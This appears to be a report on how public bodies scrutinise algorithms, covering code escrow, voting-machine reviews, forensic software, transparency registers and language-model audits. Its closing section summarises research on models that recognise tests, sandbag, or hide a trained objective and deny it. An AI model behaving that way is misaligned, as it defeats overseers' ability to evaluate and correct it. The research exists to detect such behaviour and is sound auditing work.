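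Amnesty International called on the agency to stop using the system, while the agency maintained that it complied with Swedish law. The data were seven years old when the reporters published them, so outcome data can become available just as late as code. If an agency has changed its model since then, it can say that the findings no longer apply.

### Which evidence exposed which fault

| Evidence | What it exposed | What it could not settle |
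|---|---|---|
| BOSCO's documents and Civio's other evidence | Errors that kept eligible people from the discount | How many people the errors affected |
| Cnaf's code and weights | Which characteristics raise a score, and by how much | Who ends up being checked |
| Rotterdam's model file | How characteristics combine to raise a score | Whether people with high scores made more errors |
| Outcome data from Cnaf and Sweden | Which groups the system selects too often | Which variables cause it |

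Outcome data revealed more than code about fairness between groups. Cnaf's new code did not mention sex or nationality, which might have reassured someone who read only the code, but the statistics showed that removing those variables had not removed the differences between groups. Statistics alone, however, would not have revealed that an earlier version counted people's emails, which many people would consider unreasonable even if it had treated every group equally.

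The evidence also becomes available at different times. A buyer can examine code and weights before launch, when changing them harms nobody. It could also run the model on existing claimants' records, as Cnaf did for its new score, to see before any inspector visits who would be selected. Actual results come only after inspectors have decided which of the selected claimants to follow up.

An agency has to plan ahead to collect good outcome data. It must keep checking some people at random, even though this finds fewer overpayments than following the score. It also needs to know which groups people belong to. Cnaf left nationality out of its score but had to use it in the study to measure the difference. An agency can publish the totals without releasing personal records, so outsiders don't need confidential access to see them.

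Small agencies may not have enough cases to test a score's fairness with random checks. Cnaf checks 6,000 random households a year. About 8% of households have one foreign adult, so the sample should include about 480 of them. A town that checked 100 random households would find about eight, far too few to tell whether its score treats them fairly. It could still read the weights of a simple score before buying it, or run a more complicated one on invented households. For such a town, access to the model may be more useful than its own outcome data.

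## What came of escrow and confidential code reviews

A town that wants to inspect a risk score's weights before buying it will usually have to promise to keep them secret. Advocates of confidential inspection think the public loses little from this secrecy, because inspectors can still report what they find. That is true only if the people allowed to inspect the weights do so and the public learns the results, and often one or the other has not happened.

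### How an escrow contract works

The escrow agent, the third party in an escrow contract, is usually a company that stores code for a fee. The contract starts with a list of what the supplier must deposit. Source code alone is rarely enough, because a programmer new to the benefit program would also need its build instructions, the outside components it relies on and its settings file. If the list omits the settings file, the agency could receive a program without its income limit.

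Someone then has to check the deposit. The cheapest check confirms that the files are present and that they open. In a more thorough check, a technician builds the program on a clean computer using only the deposit. The most thorough check compares the result with the program the agency is running. Each check costs more than the last, so an agency with a tight budget may stop at the first. It could then discover years later that a component is missing and the supplier's programmers have all left.

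The contract also lists the events that release the deposit, typically the supplier's bankruptcy, its decision to stop supporting the product, or a serious failure to maintain it. The agency tells the escrow agent that one of these has occurred, the supplier has some time to object, and an arbitrator or a court settles any dispute. Most of these triggers are meant to keep the service running, so that an office can go on paying benefits after its supplier fails. They don't help a claimant whose payment is wrong while the supplier is still maintaining the product. To use escrow for scrutiny, the agency has to negotiate a different trigger, such as a request from the state auditor or an order from a court hearing a claimant's appeal.

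Deposits also become outdated. If a supplier deposits its program in January and releases a correction every month, by December the agent is holding a version that nobody uses. The contract can require a new deposit with every release, but then someone has to check each one. Canada's rule that suppliers deliver every released version to the department removes the need for an agent and for a trigger to hand over the code, but someone still has to check each version.

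Weights can go into escrow in the same way. For a logistic regression, the deposit might be a page of numbers. For a language model, it would need to include the weights, the code that runs them and the file that specifies how text is split into fragments. A technician could check the deposit by running it and the live system on the same questions, with any randomness switched off, and comparing the answers. The most useful trigger for release might be the developer withdrawing the model, since an agency may have to explain a letter that the model drafted two years earlier. The agency would also need to have kept its own system prompt and documents, or the released model would not behave like the chatbot it had used.

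### Wisconsin's recount law

Wisconsin requires companies that sell voting systems to place their vote-counting source code in escrow with the Wisconsin Elections Commission within 90 days of approval and within 10 days of any later change, according to the text published by the Wisconsin Legislature. In a recount, each party may name people to examine the code if they sign a confidentiality agreement. The commission first had to apply the law in its March 2018 decision, *Jill Stein Campaign Request for Access to Software Components*, and knew of no other state with a similar law at the time.

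Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate, had asked for access on December 6, 2016, while the state was recounting that year's votes. The escrow itself seems to have worked. A testing laboratory obtained the deposited code for every system used in the election and separated the parts that recorded and tallied votes. The parties then disagreed about what "access" meant.

Stein's campaign proposed 145 person-weeks of work over two and a half months. Its experts would read the code, think of ways to attack the system, and test whether the attacks worked. The two main vendors, Election Systems & Software (ES&S) and Dominion, proposed that the campaign watch each machine count 100 test ballots and be allowed to read the machine's logs, without seeing any of the code.

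The commission rejected both plans. It gave the campaign 36 person-weeks of review time, enough for 12 people for three weeks. They could read the code on a screen, use approved tools to look for common programming mistakes, and mark the test ballots themselves. They could not run the code or try out attacks. The vendors could watch, and the campaign had to pay its own costs. Wisconsin had used 11 voting systems, so an equal split would have left little more than three person-weeks for each, though reviewers would have seen only the vote-counting parts.

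The commission reasoned that the law concerned the accuracy of the 2016 count, and that a hypothetical security flaw had no bearing on it. A flaw that nobody exploited changes no votes, but Stein's supporters worried that somebody had exploited one. Associated Press' *Review of Wisconsin voting machines could be made public* reported that examining the code could reveal tampering. Detecting it would also have required comparing the code in escrow with the code on the machines, because an attacker would have altered only the copy on the machines. The law does require a procedure for confirming that the two match.

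### The fight over what reviewers could say

ES&S and Dominion sued in April 2018, before anyone had read any of the code. They wanted the confidentiality agreement to bar Stein's side from publishing any conclusions or criticism, arguing that an opinion formed by reading secret code would disclose confidential information.

Judge Stephen Ehlke rejected this in December. He compared the reviewers to a nutritionist who sees the secret formula for Coca-Cola and says the drink is unhealthy without revealing the recipe, Ballot Access News reported. ES&S appealed, and the Wisconsin Court of Appeals ruled against it in April 2020 (*Dominion Voting Sys., Inc. v. Wis. Elections Comm'n*). The court held that the law protects the software components but does not stop reviewers from giving opinions about them, according to a summary by Hamilton Consulting, a Wisconsin government affairs firm.

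The ruling draws a workable line for inspection contracts, but an opinion without evidence may not persuade many people. If a reviewer says that a machine miscounts certain ballots and the vendor denies it, the reviewer can't publish the faulty code. They could, however, describe a ballot that triggers the fault, so that any election official with the same machine could repeat the test. The commission's terms partly allowed this, since the campaign could mark its own test ballots.

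The state's Supreme Court declined to take the case by a deadline in September 2020, according to *Stein Recount Scores Legal Wins*, Schwab's article in the Green Party's newspaper. By then nearly four years had passed, and the next presidential election was weeks away. Stein was still discussing plans for the inspection with her chosen expert, the computer scientist J. Alex Halderman. She had won in court each time, but it is unclear whether the inspection ever took place, and no findings seem to have come out.

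Stein blamed the vendors for the delay. Their lawsuit accounts for about two and a half years of it, but the commission had already taken 15 months to settle the terms of access. The Daily Beast reported that, by 2018, attorneys' fees had used up about $2.6 million of the money Stein had raised for recounts in three states. Few people with a grievance about a public program could raise anywhere near that much.

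Wisconsin was also slow to carry out the rest of the law, which requires the Wisconsin Elections Commission to write rules that ensure the security, review and verification of voting software. In October 2021 the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau, which audits state agencies, found that the rules did not address security. An earlier proposal had expired in March 2020, and a new one was awaiting the governor's approval two years later, according to the commission's *Progress Implementing Legislative Audit Bureau Recommendations* (2022).

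Meanwhile, the paper ballots had provided a better check on the 2016 result than the code could have. Officials recounted about 58% of them by hand. The statewide recount changed Donald Trump's lead by 131 votes out of almost 3 million, and the commission attributed the discrepancies to human error. Schwab also credits the recount with ending the use of one model, the Optech Eagle, after observers in Racine County saw it miscount ballots, which they could do without the source code. The audit bureau does not name the machine, but it records that in September 2017 the commission set a date for withdrawing one type because it might miss votes marked with the wrong kind of pen.

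### California's two-month review

California's Top-to-Bottom Review of 2007 went much faster. Debra Bowen, the secretary of state, had the power to decide which voting systems counties could use. She contracted with the University of California to examine systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, all of which the state had already certified. Blaze wrote in *California voting systems code review now released* that 42 researchers, including him, worked for two months. Some read source code, some read the documentation, and "red teams" tried to break into the machines.

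According to EFF, the work began on May 31. The red teams' reports came out in late July and the source code reports by August 2. Bowen announced her decisions on August 3, six months before the presidential primary. The California Secretary of State lists 18 source code reviewers for the three systems. If they all worked full time for eight weeks, each system got about 48 person-weeks, more than Wisconsin later allowed for all 11 of its systems together.

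The code reviewers found serious problems in every system. Diebold's software had design flaws that attackers could exploit to affect the outcome of an election, according to the summary Rubin (2007) quotes in *California source code study results*. The fullest public explanation of how such flaws worked is about Hart's system, in *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System* by Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues (2007).

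Hart's machines were connected to one another at the polling place and mostly did not check whether the devices they were connected to were genuine. A voter could plug into the network, take over a voting machine and add votes. A poll worker could use the maintenance connection to replace the software on all the machines in a precinct. The reviewers stressed that these attacks would use functions Hart had deliberately built in, not programming mistakes. Even a perfect test of whether the program followed its design would therefore have missed these weaknesses.

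Other flaws let an attack on one machine spread across a county. After an election, officials connected the machines to a program called SERVO, which backed up their records and checked that they were working properly. SERVO did not check incoming data carefully enough, so an attacker who controlled one machine could use it to take over SERVO and then reprogram every other machine in the county. The whole county also used one secret key to protect the memory cards that carried the votes. Each polling-place machine stored a copy insecurely, so anyone who broke into one machine could forge results for all of them.

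Inguva and colleagues could not confirm everything in two months. They tested parts of the SERVO attack but ran out of time to try it from beginning to end. They said so in the report, so readers could judge how far to trust that finding.

The red teams also compromised all three systems by attacking the machines. Reading the code helped explain how far an attack could spread and whether a small repair would stop it. The reviewers thought some of Hart's problems might have no simple, effective fix.

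### What California did with the findings

*E-voting machine vendors, election officials slam review* (Harmon, 2007) reported that vendors and election officials complained at a public hearing on July 30 that the review ignored the precautions officials take in a real election. That was true of the red teams. Their lead investigator, Matt Bishop, explained in his *Overview of Red Team Reports* that they made no assumptions about such safeguards. A locked door or a watchful poll worker might well have stopped some attacks, but a buyer needs to know what the technology can withstand on its own before deciding which precautions to pay for. The Hart code reviewers did discuss precautions, and pointed out that checking the paper records by hand would defend against some of the attacks. They declined to say whether California should keep using the system, and left that decision to Bowen.

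Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately reapproved them with conditions. According to EFF, one condition was that if a voting device crashed, officials had to take it out of service, check every vote on it by hand and reinstall its software before using it again. She also limited the number of Diebold and Sequoia touchscreen machines, but not Hart's. Her decision was a compromise, and Avi Rubin, a computer scientist who studies voting security, thought the reports were reason to end the use of the machines in public elections.

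Bowen was harsher with ES&S, which had not complied with the review of its InkaVote Plus system, used in Los Angeles County. She withdrew the system's approval entirely. The security expert Bruce Schneier had complained that vendors faced no penalty for refusing to cooperate and would refuse more often in future, but he updated *More on the California Voting Machine Review* to note the withdrawal. ES&S evidently accepted inspection to avoid losing the county, and by October the state had a source code report and a red team report on InkaVote Plus. Bowen approved the system with conditions in January 2008.

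The public reports described what an attacker could do in enough detail for officials to take precautions, but they did not disclose the code. The vendors kept their copyright and most of their secrets. This is the best evidence in the record for confidential inspection, but the state had 42 researchers to do the work, and few agencies that buy a benefits program could call on a similar team.

### Forensic software in criminal cases

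Courts have also let experts inspect a program's code on behalf of people accused partly on the basis of its output. The three best-known American examples involve two DNA programs and a breathalyser.

DNA programs help when a sample from a weapon or clothing contains several people's DNA. They calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the defendant had contributed to the mixture than if an unknown person had. To get it, they calculate a ratio for each of several locations in the DNA and multiply these ratios. If three locations give 10, 5 and 0.2, the result is 10, which slightly favours the prosecution.

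New York City's medical examiner developed such a program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and used it in more than a thousand cases. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the city to show the code to Kevin Johnson's defence, which had to keep it confidential. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program left a location out of the calculation, without telling the user, when the genetic variants found there were, taken together, very common in the population. The omission could help or harm a defendant. In the example above, leaving out the third location would raise the result from 10 to 50, and leaving out the first would lower it to 1.

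A confidentiality order barred Adams from publishing the code. The judge lifted it in October 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which then put the code online. By then the medical examiner had stopped using the program for new cases. The inspection had helped one defendant's lawyers about a year before it could help anyone convicted in the other cases.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave the defence access to TrueAllele, a commercial DNA program with about 170,000 lines of code. The company had offered a supervised inspection, with only handwritten notes allowed. Its founder argued that reading all the code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years, but an expert who can run the program and search the code doesn't need to read every line. The judges concluded that a court could not tell whether the program carried out its scientific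 method correctly unless the defence could examine it independently, and that a protective order would be enough to guard the company's secrets. They did not decide whether the program was accurate.

New Jersey's Supreme Court had gone further in *State v. Chun* (2008), a challenge to the Alcotest 7110, a breathalyser used against drivers across the state. Two firms examined its code, one for the defendants and one for the manufacturer, Dräger. The defendants' reviewers listed thousands of departures from good programming practice, most of which the court considered irrelevant to the readings. But the review also found an error that could make the machine report the wrong result. The machine normally takes two breath samples, and a third if the first two disagree too much. When it took a third, the program tried to store more data than it had reserved space for.

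Few drivers give a third sample, so ordinary testing could easily have missed the mistake. The court found the breathalyser generally reliable, but ordered a correction to the software and told the state to recalculate the affected results in the meantime. It could also explain its reasons in a published judgment, so defendants in other cases could rely on them.

### Who could act on the findings?

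The experts' skill does not explain why some of these reviews achieved more than others. Halderman read code for California in 2007, and his work led to a decision within about nine weeks. Stein also chose him for Wisconsin, where he may never have seen the code. In September 2020, a court in Georgia let voting-rights plaintiffs test one of the state's touchscreen voting machines. Halderman and Drew Springall of Auburn University found vulnerabilities in nearly every part that an attacker could reach, including one that could let an attacker spread malicious software from a county's central system to all its machines. Their report stayed sealed for about two years, as Halderman recounted on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre.

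California's reviewers worked for a client who could ban the product. That power made vendors cooperate and meant the findings could be used immediately. New Jersey's Supreme Court could likewise order a repair. Stein's experts could at most have published an opinion and hoped the commission would act on it. The Cour des comptes was in a similar position after it examined Parcoursup.

Money and time also mattered. California hired its reviewers and gave them a deadline, since an approaching election would make a late report much less useful. Wisconsin's law set deadlines for depositing the code, but the commission had none for showing it to anyone, so each month of argument helped those who didn't want it inspected. California's deadline left the SERVO attack untested, but a partial report in August was more useful to Bowen than a complete one after the primary.

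The right to publish was settled in advance in California, but in Wisconsin it took over two years of litigation. Swiss Post's first access terms included a renewable 45-day wait, which might have caused a similar delay if the cryptographers had accepted the terms.

There are only a few cases, and California had all the advantages at once, so they can't show which one mattered most. They also leave out any review after which a supplier quietly corrected a fault or an agency suppressed the report. Most concern elections or criminal trials, where the losing side has lawyers and a reason to fight. Someone who loses 50 a week in benefits also has a reason to fight, but seldom has a lawyer.

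An agency buying a benefits program has something like Bowen's power just before it signs the contract, and again when the contract comes up for renewal. It could pay reviewers to finish before those dates, and have the supplier agree in advance that the reviewers may publish their conclusions and an example of any fault. Halfway through the contract, the agency is in a much weaker position, because it has to keep paying benefits while it looks for another supplier.

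## Whether transparency registers lead to scrutiny

Few of the systems that public bodies buy will ever get a paid code review or a court case, but publishing descriptions of them is much cheaper. A transparency register is a list of these descriptions. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish one in September 2020. If a description gave claimants and their lawyers enough information to challenge a decision, governments would have less reason to insist on seeing code or weights.

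Most governments don't even require their agencies to list their uses of AI. In an OECD survey, 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government, but only three had mandatory lists and another ten had voluntary ones, according to Das and Guha's *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026).

### What an entry contains

The UK register follows a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). One record covers Find Exporters, which the Department for Business and Trade uses to predict which companies sell goods abroad. Officials then decide which companies to contact with offers of help, according to National Technology News' *UK government releases insight into how it uses AI tools*. Records cover the training data, the underlying technology, how risks are managed and the part staff play in decisions,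 according to a UK government press release.

A company could learn from such a record why an official had called. But it might not be able to recalculate its own score, because the standard doesn't require departments to publish a tool's code or weights, or to link to them. On the register's search page, the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records*, readers can filter records by organisation, function, phase and region, but not by whether the code is public.

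The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) also lets departments leave out anything that freedom of information law would let them withhold, such as details that would help people cheat a tool. It usually recommends describing such details more vaguely rather than omitting them. It warns departments not to claim commercial secrecy too freely, and tells them to make suppliers aware of the register when they invite bids.

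A department using the lone-parent risk score from the earlier example could truthfully describe it as a statistical model that uses household circumstances to choose cases for review. A claimant would learn that the score exists, but not that being a lone parent doubles the odds. A fuller description could reveal that, as Cnaf's note did by giving odds ratios, but the department would then be publishing the weights.

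When a department can't inspect a product's code or weights, the description in the register may be all the public gets. In November 2025 a member of parliament asked how public bodies could explain AI-driven decisions when the underlying models are proprietary. Ian Murray, a technology minister, began his reply by citing the duty to comply with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). But a department's description of a proprietary model is limited by what the supplier has explained.

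### How complete is the UK register?

The ATRS has been mandatory for government departments since February 2024, and the government has extended the duty to other central bodies that deal with the public. Councils and police forces can publish records voluntarily, and a few have. A tool needs a record if it is in use or on trial and either significantly influences decisions about people or interacts directly with the public. A benefits risk score and a chatbot on a public website both need records, but an official's use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings does not.

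Making the standard mandatory seems to have worked better than leaving it voluntary. The register had 59 records in May 2025, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Officials had added 53 of them in the previous 12 months and the other six in the first two and a half years. By April 2026 the total was 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. An undated but evidently later count, Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, found 136 records from 73 public bodies, none of which had published more than six.

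Outsiders cannot tell whether these records cover nearly all the tools in use or only a small share. The Government Digital Service, which helps run the register, reported that by the end of 2025 departments had met a target of publishing records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March that year. The target excluded arm's-length bodies, the agencies that deliver many public services, and relied on departments to find their own tools. Murray told Parliament in February 2026 that no single mandatory system counts every AI tool in use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026).

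Enforcement is also weak. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), which compares the UK with China, explains that a UK public body can use a tool without registering it and face no formal consequences. A senior official in each body is responsible for the accuracy of its records, but nobody outside the body verifies them. Murray pointed to one source of pressure. Before a team receives money for a relevant tool, it must commit to publishing a record. That should help with new projects, but it does less about tools that departments have already paid for, and a team may be slow to publish once it has the money.

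### Australia's transparency statements

Australia asks each agency for one general statement about its use of AI, not a record for each tool. Most federal agencies outside defence and intelligence had to publish theirs by February 2025. Six months later, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair looked for the statements for *AI Transparency in Practice* (2026). They searched the web as a technically skilled member of the public might, then checked agencies' websites one by one. There was no public list of the statements or of the agencies that had to publish them.

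The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which oversees the policy, later gave the researchers a list of 92 agencies it considered bound by the policy and fully compliant. One of the 92 had closed in 2014. With additions from this list, the researchers had 110 statements, some of them voluntary. They found none for another 30 bodies that the policy might cover, including the National Disability Insurance Agency, whose decisions matter a great deal to disabled people. The DTA considered those 30 outside the policy's scope, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

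Many of the statements they did find were uninformative:

| Problem | Statements out of 110 |
|---|---:|
| Repeats or paraphrases the official wording about effects on the public | 19 |
| Does not address human oversight | 14 |
| Does not mention an accountable official | 11 |
| Mentions an official but gives no role or contact details | 7 |
| Leaves it unclear whether the agency uses AI | 5 |

Half of the 14 agencies that did not address human oversight were using AI. The 19 that copied the official wording had technically complied. The Treasury, for example, wrote that it does not use AI in ways that the public may interact with or be significantly affected by "without human intervention". A reader can't tell whether the Treasury has no AI that affects the public, or has some and makes an official check the results. The researchers blamed the official standard, which combines several questions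 in one sentence.

One team member read and coded all the statements, so a second reader might have disagreed about what counts as a paraphrase. Missing names or contact addresses are harder to dispute. The researchers found the statements most useful when agencies described particular tools. IP Australia, which registers trade marks, explained that the public deals directly with its fully automated trade mark checker, so an applicant who reads the statement knows what to ask about.

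An agency that ignores the policy faces no penalty, and the courts would probably not enforce it. From December 10, 2026, organisations covered by Australia's privacy law, including many federal agencies, will be legally required to describe automated decision-making in their privacy policies. An updated AI policy also requires agencies to keep internal registers of their riskier uses of AI, but does not require them to publish those registers in their statements.

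### The Netherlands and France

The Dutch national register, launched in December 2022, has about ten times as many entries as the UK's. But a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, cited by Peljto and colleagues, found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights. The Dutch template also has no separate field for training data, so a claimant might not learn whose past cases a risk score was built on.

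Pénicaud told the Assemblée nationale that the Netherlands, despite its large register, had recently had another scandal over a predictive system. One could reasonably expect a register to help people notice a bad model, though it would be unfair to expect it to prevent one.

In France, Odap's volunteers gather much of the information themselves. They found most of their few budget figures in reports by the Cour des comptes and in agencies' applications for modernisation grants. Even official auditors can't always get this information. France Travail, the national employment agency, could not tell the Cour des comptes what it had budgeted for AI in 2023 and 2024. When Odap can't find something, it records the gap in its inventory, so a journalist or a member of parliament can at least ask the agency about it.

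### Who uses the entries?

Most citizens don't read registers, and many don't want to. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, BritainThinks' research for the UK government, found that participants wanted as much information as possible to be available somewhere, but expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. BritainThinks thought publication might slightly increase public understanding and trust. The Government Digital Service evaluated both effects in March 2026 by analysing published records, but its progress report gives no results. Analysing records can show whether they are clear, but the evaluators would have to ask people to find out whether the records change their trust.

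If registers are really for experts, they should meet experts' needs, but so far they often don't. Dutch oversight bodies and campaign groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the entries were of limited use to them. British campaigners keep their own list, the Tracking Automated Government register, which Public Law Project's *ATRS joint letter* (2024) recommends for further information.

Canada provides the clearest example of outsiders using published descriptions. Its departments must publish an impact assessment for each automated decision system covered by the federal directive. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2025) reports that they had published 22 by August 2024, more than five years after the requirement began. William Tao, a lawyer who represents immigrants and refugees, uses the immigration department's assessments as his main public source on its automated systems.

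One of them covered a tool that sorts applications to Canada's international youth work programme. The department had also published an analysis of how the tool affected people of different sexes and ages, which Tao had not expected. From it, he and other immigration lawyers learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants. They can now ask whether a client's nationality sent the application down a slower or stricter route.

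But the lawyers found this in a supporting document that departments rarely publish, not in the standard questionnaire. Kaye does not report that it led to a lawsuit or a change in the tool. Clear cases of a register entry leading to either are hard to find, partly because registers are new. Civio asked for BOSCO's code in 2018, two years before any city had a register. Entries may also contribute without being mentioned, since a journalist who finds a tool on a register and then requests its documents will usually write about the documents.

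There is better evidence that registers affect the officials who fill them in. Nieuwenhuizen found that completing an entry made Dutch civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. She called registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". An official who has to name the legal basis for a risk score may discover that there isn't one, and could then fix or drop the score before outsiders hear of it. This can happen even if nobody reads the register, but only if officials are honest with themselves, and the public would see no sign of it.

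### Do registers leave out the tools that matter?

Critics say that governments register harmless tools and leave out controversial ones. According to Peljto and colleagues, Cath and Jansen made this argument in 2022 about Amsterdam and Helsinki, whose registers covered mostly uncontentious office uses and omitted welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. They warned of "ethics theater", in which a government gets credit for openness without disclosing anything people would object to. Find Exporters is a harmless tool in this sense, since a company it overlooks loses only an offer of help.

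The criticism is less convincing for the UK register as a whole, which also includes a Home Office tool for routing visit visa applications. It may apply more strongly to the public database of high-risk systems that the EU's AI Act requires. Authorities will register systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control in a section the public can't see. The European Commission's guidelines also give logistic regression as an example of a technique that isn't AI. If authorities follow them, a score like Cnaf's might never appear in the database, although it affects far more people than many systems that will. The UK avoids this problem by including statistical models and other complex algorithms in its definition.

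Defenders of registers reply that people have to know a system exists before they can ask about it. Civio, for example, could ask for BOSCO's code only because it knew about BOSCO. In 2022, a House of Lords committee found that, without a central register, it was "virtually impossible" to find out where the justice system was using AI, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI in justice system*. The problem remained in September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* reported that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them.

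The reply is a good argument for having registers, but it also strengthens the critics' complaint. If nobody can ask about an unlisted tool, leaving out a fraud detector does more harm than leaving out a meeting scheduler. The Lords committee in effect accepted this, since it wanted a mandatory register and penalties for public bodies that failed to comply.

Registers could also make scrutiny easier. Das and Guha compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and found that registers rarely have fields for how to appeal, the system's legal basis or any evaluation by someone outside the agency. An agency could add whether it holds the code or weights, who may inspect them, and where to read the inspectors' findings. Its contract with the supplier would already contain the first two answers.

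## What access to weights adds to testing a language model

An agency could use its register entry to name the people who may inspect a language model's weights. That would help the public only if those people could find faults that ordinary testing misses. Nobody can read a language model's weights the way they can read those of a small risk score, and researchers disagree about how much access to them helps an inspector.

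Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than a model's outputs. Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* stressed that testers don't need to understand a model's inner workings and that their access carries fewer risks. The paper left open when an auditor needs more than that, a question later experiments have partly answered.

### How many prompts does a test need?

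Suppose a benefits chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer once in every 10,000 prompts. Each prompt has a 0.9999 chance of missing the fault, so *n* independent prompts have a 0.9999^n chance of all missing it. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once has to bring that figure down to 5%:

```
0.9999^n = 0.05
n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) = about 30,000
```

As a rule of thumb, dividing 3 by a fault's frequency gives the number of prompts a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A fault that appears once in a million prompts would take about 3 million. A tester who doesn't see a particular fault in 30,000 prompts can be 95% confident that it appears less than once in 10,000, but can't conclude that it never appears.

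A computer can send 30,000 prompts overnight, but marking the answers would take a person 500 hours at one a minute. The agency could have another language model mark them, but if that model detects only half of the wrong answers, the tester needs 60,000 prompts.

The prompts also have to resemble what the public will ask. Suppose the chatbot goes wrong only when carers ask about two benefits at once. If officials write the test questions themselves and include this kind a tenth as often as the public would ask it, they need 300,000 prompts instead of 30,000, and if they include none, they won't find the fault however many prompts they run. An office that already runs a chatbot can take questions from its logs, but an office buying its first one has to guess what people will ask.

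This arithmetic still applies when an inspector has the weights, but the inspector can use a gradient search to look for failures instead of choosing prompts at random. The search may find a particular failure much sooner, though it won't show how often that failure would occur in ordinary use.

The arithmetic also assumes that the model behaves the same in a test as at work. Models increasingly recognise tests, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the main reasons outsiders learn too little from testing a finished model. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has also shown with OpenAI that such awareness affects how models behave. If a model is careful only when a prompt looks like a test, 30,000 good answers are weak evidence of how it will answer claimants.

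Testers can reduce the problem by making their prompts look like real messages. An inspector with the weights can also alter the model's activations. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write computer code in a different style whenever it recognised a test. By altering its activations, they got it to write in its everyday style even when the prompt contained a clear sign of testing. But they knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour themselves, and an inspector of a commercial model would not have that knowledge.

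### Private tests, fixed versions and retraining

Someone with the weights can run any number of tests on their own computers. The supplier of a rented model can see the test questions, limit how many an account may send, and train the next version on them. Running the model privately also lets an agency test it on real letters from claimants without sending those letters to a company.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and colleagues tested how well retraining reveals abilities that a model hides by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Tests of outputs failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Retraining a sandbagging model on a single correct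 answer restored its full performance. But retraining sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

Retraining is most useful to a government that wants to know whether a model could help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack. A benefits office has less reason to worry that its chatbot is more capable than it looks. Some suppliers offer fine-tuning as a service, so an inspector can do some retraining without access to the weights.

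An inspector can also measure a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. Researchers call this kind of study interpretability. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a simpler model that separates activations into thousands of components. Many of these respond to a recognisable subject, such as recipes or government regulation. If a component for flattery became active whenever a chatbot answered an official, the inspector would have reason to test how the chatbot answers officials.

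### The search for a hidden objective

In the best-known experiment on what these tools add, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a model and asked other researchers to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Reward models have flaws and may give high scores to answers that people wouldn't prefer. Marks and colleagues gave their model documents describing a long list of such flaws and trained it to exploit them. According to one document, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The researchers then trained it not to admit what it was doing.

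Four teams that did not know the objective had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with both the weights and the training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not.

The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and no team had the weights without the data, so the experiment can't show how much the weights contributed. The data included the documents about the flaws, so a team that noticed chocolate in a strange recipe could search for the word and find the explanation. The successful teams searched the data, tested the model's behaviour and used sparse autoencoders. Because only one team worked without the weights and data, its failure could also have been bad luck.

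The researchers later tested individual techniques, already knowing what they were looking for. One technique, which needed neither the weights nor the data, was to have the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. In those messages, the model revealed things it had learned to conceal when answering as the assistant. Ordinary chat services don't allow this, but a supplier could allow it for an inspector without handing over the weights. The fourth team might have succeeded with only slightly better access.

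### What happened without the training data

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026), a follow-up, comes closer to isolating the effect of seeing inside a model, because its investigator had no access to the training data. The researchers made 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained not to confess to it. The investigator, an AI agent, examined each version 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

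The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Its best result, 58%, also came without access to the model's internals. In that set-up, a helper model wrote varied text openings, the model being tested continued them, and the agent read the continuations.

The tools that used the model's internals did worse. One altered the activations to push the model towards honesty, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. These models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. The five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to investigate, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models trained harder not to confess.

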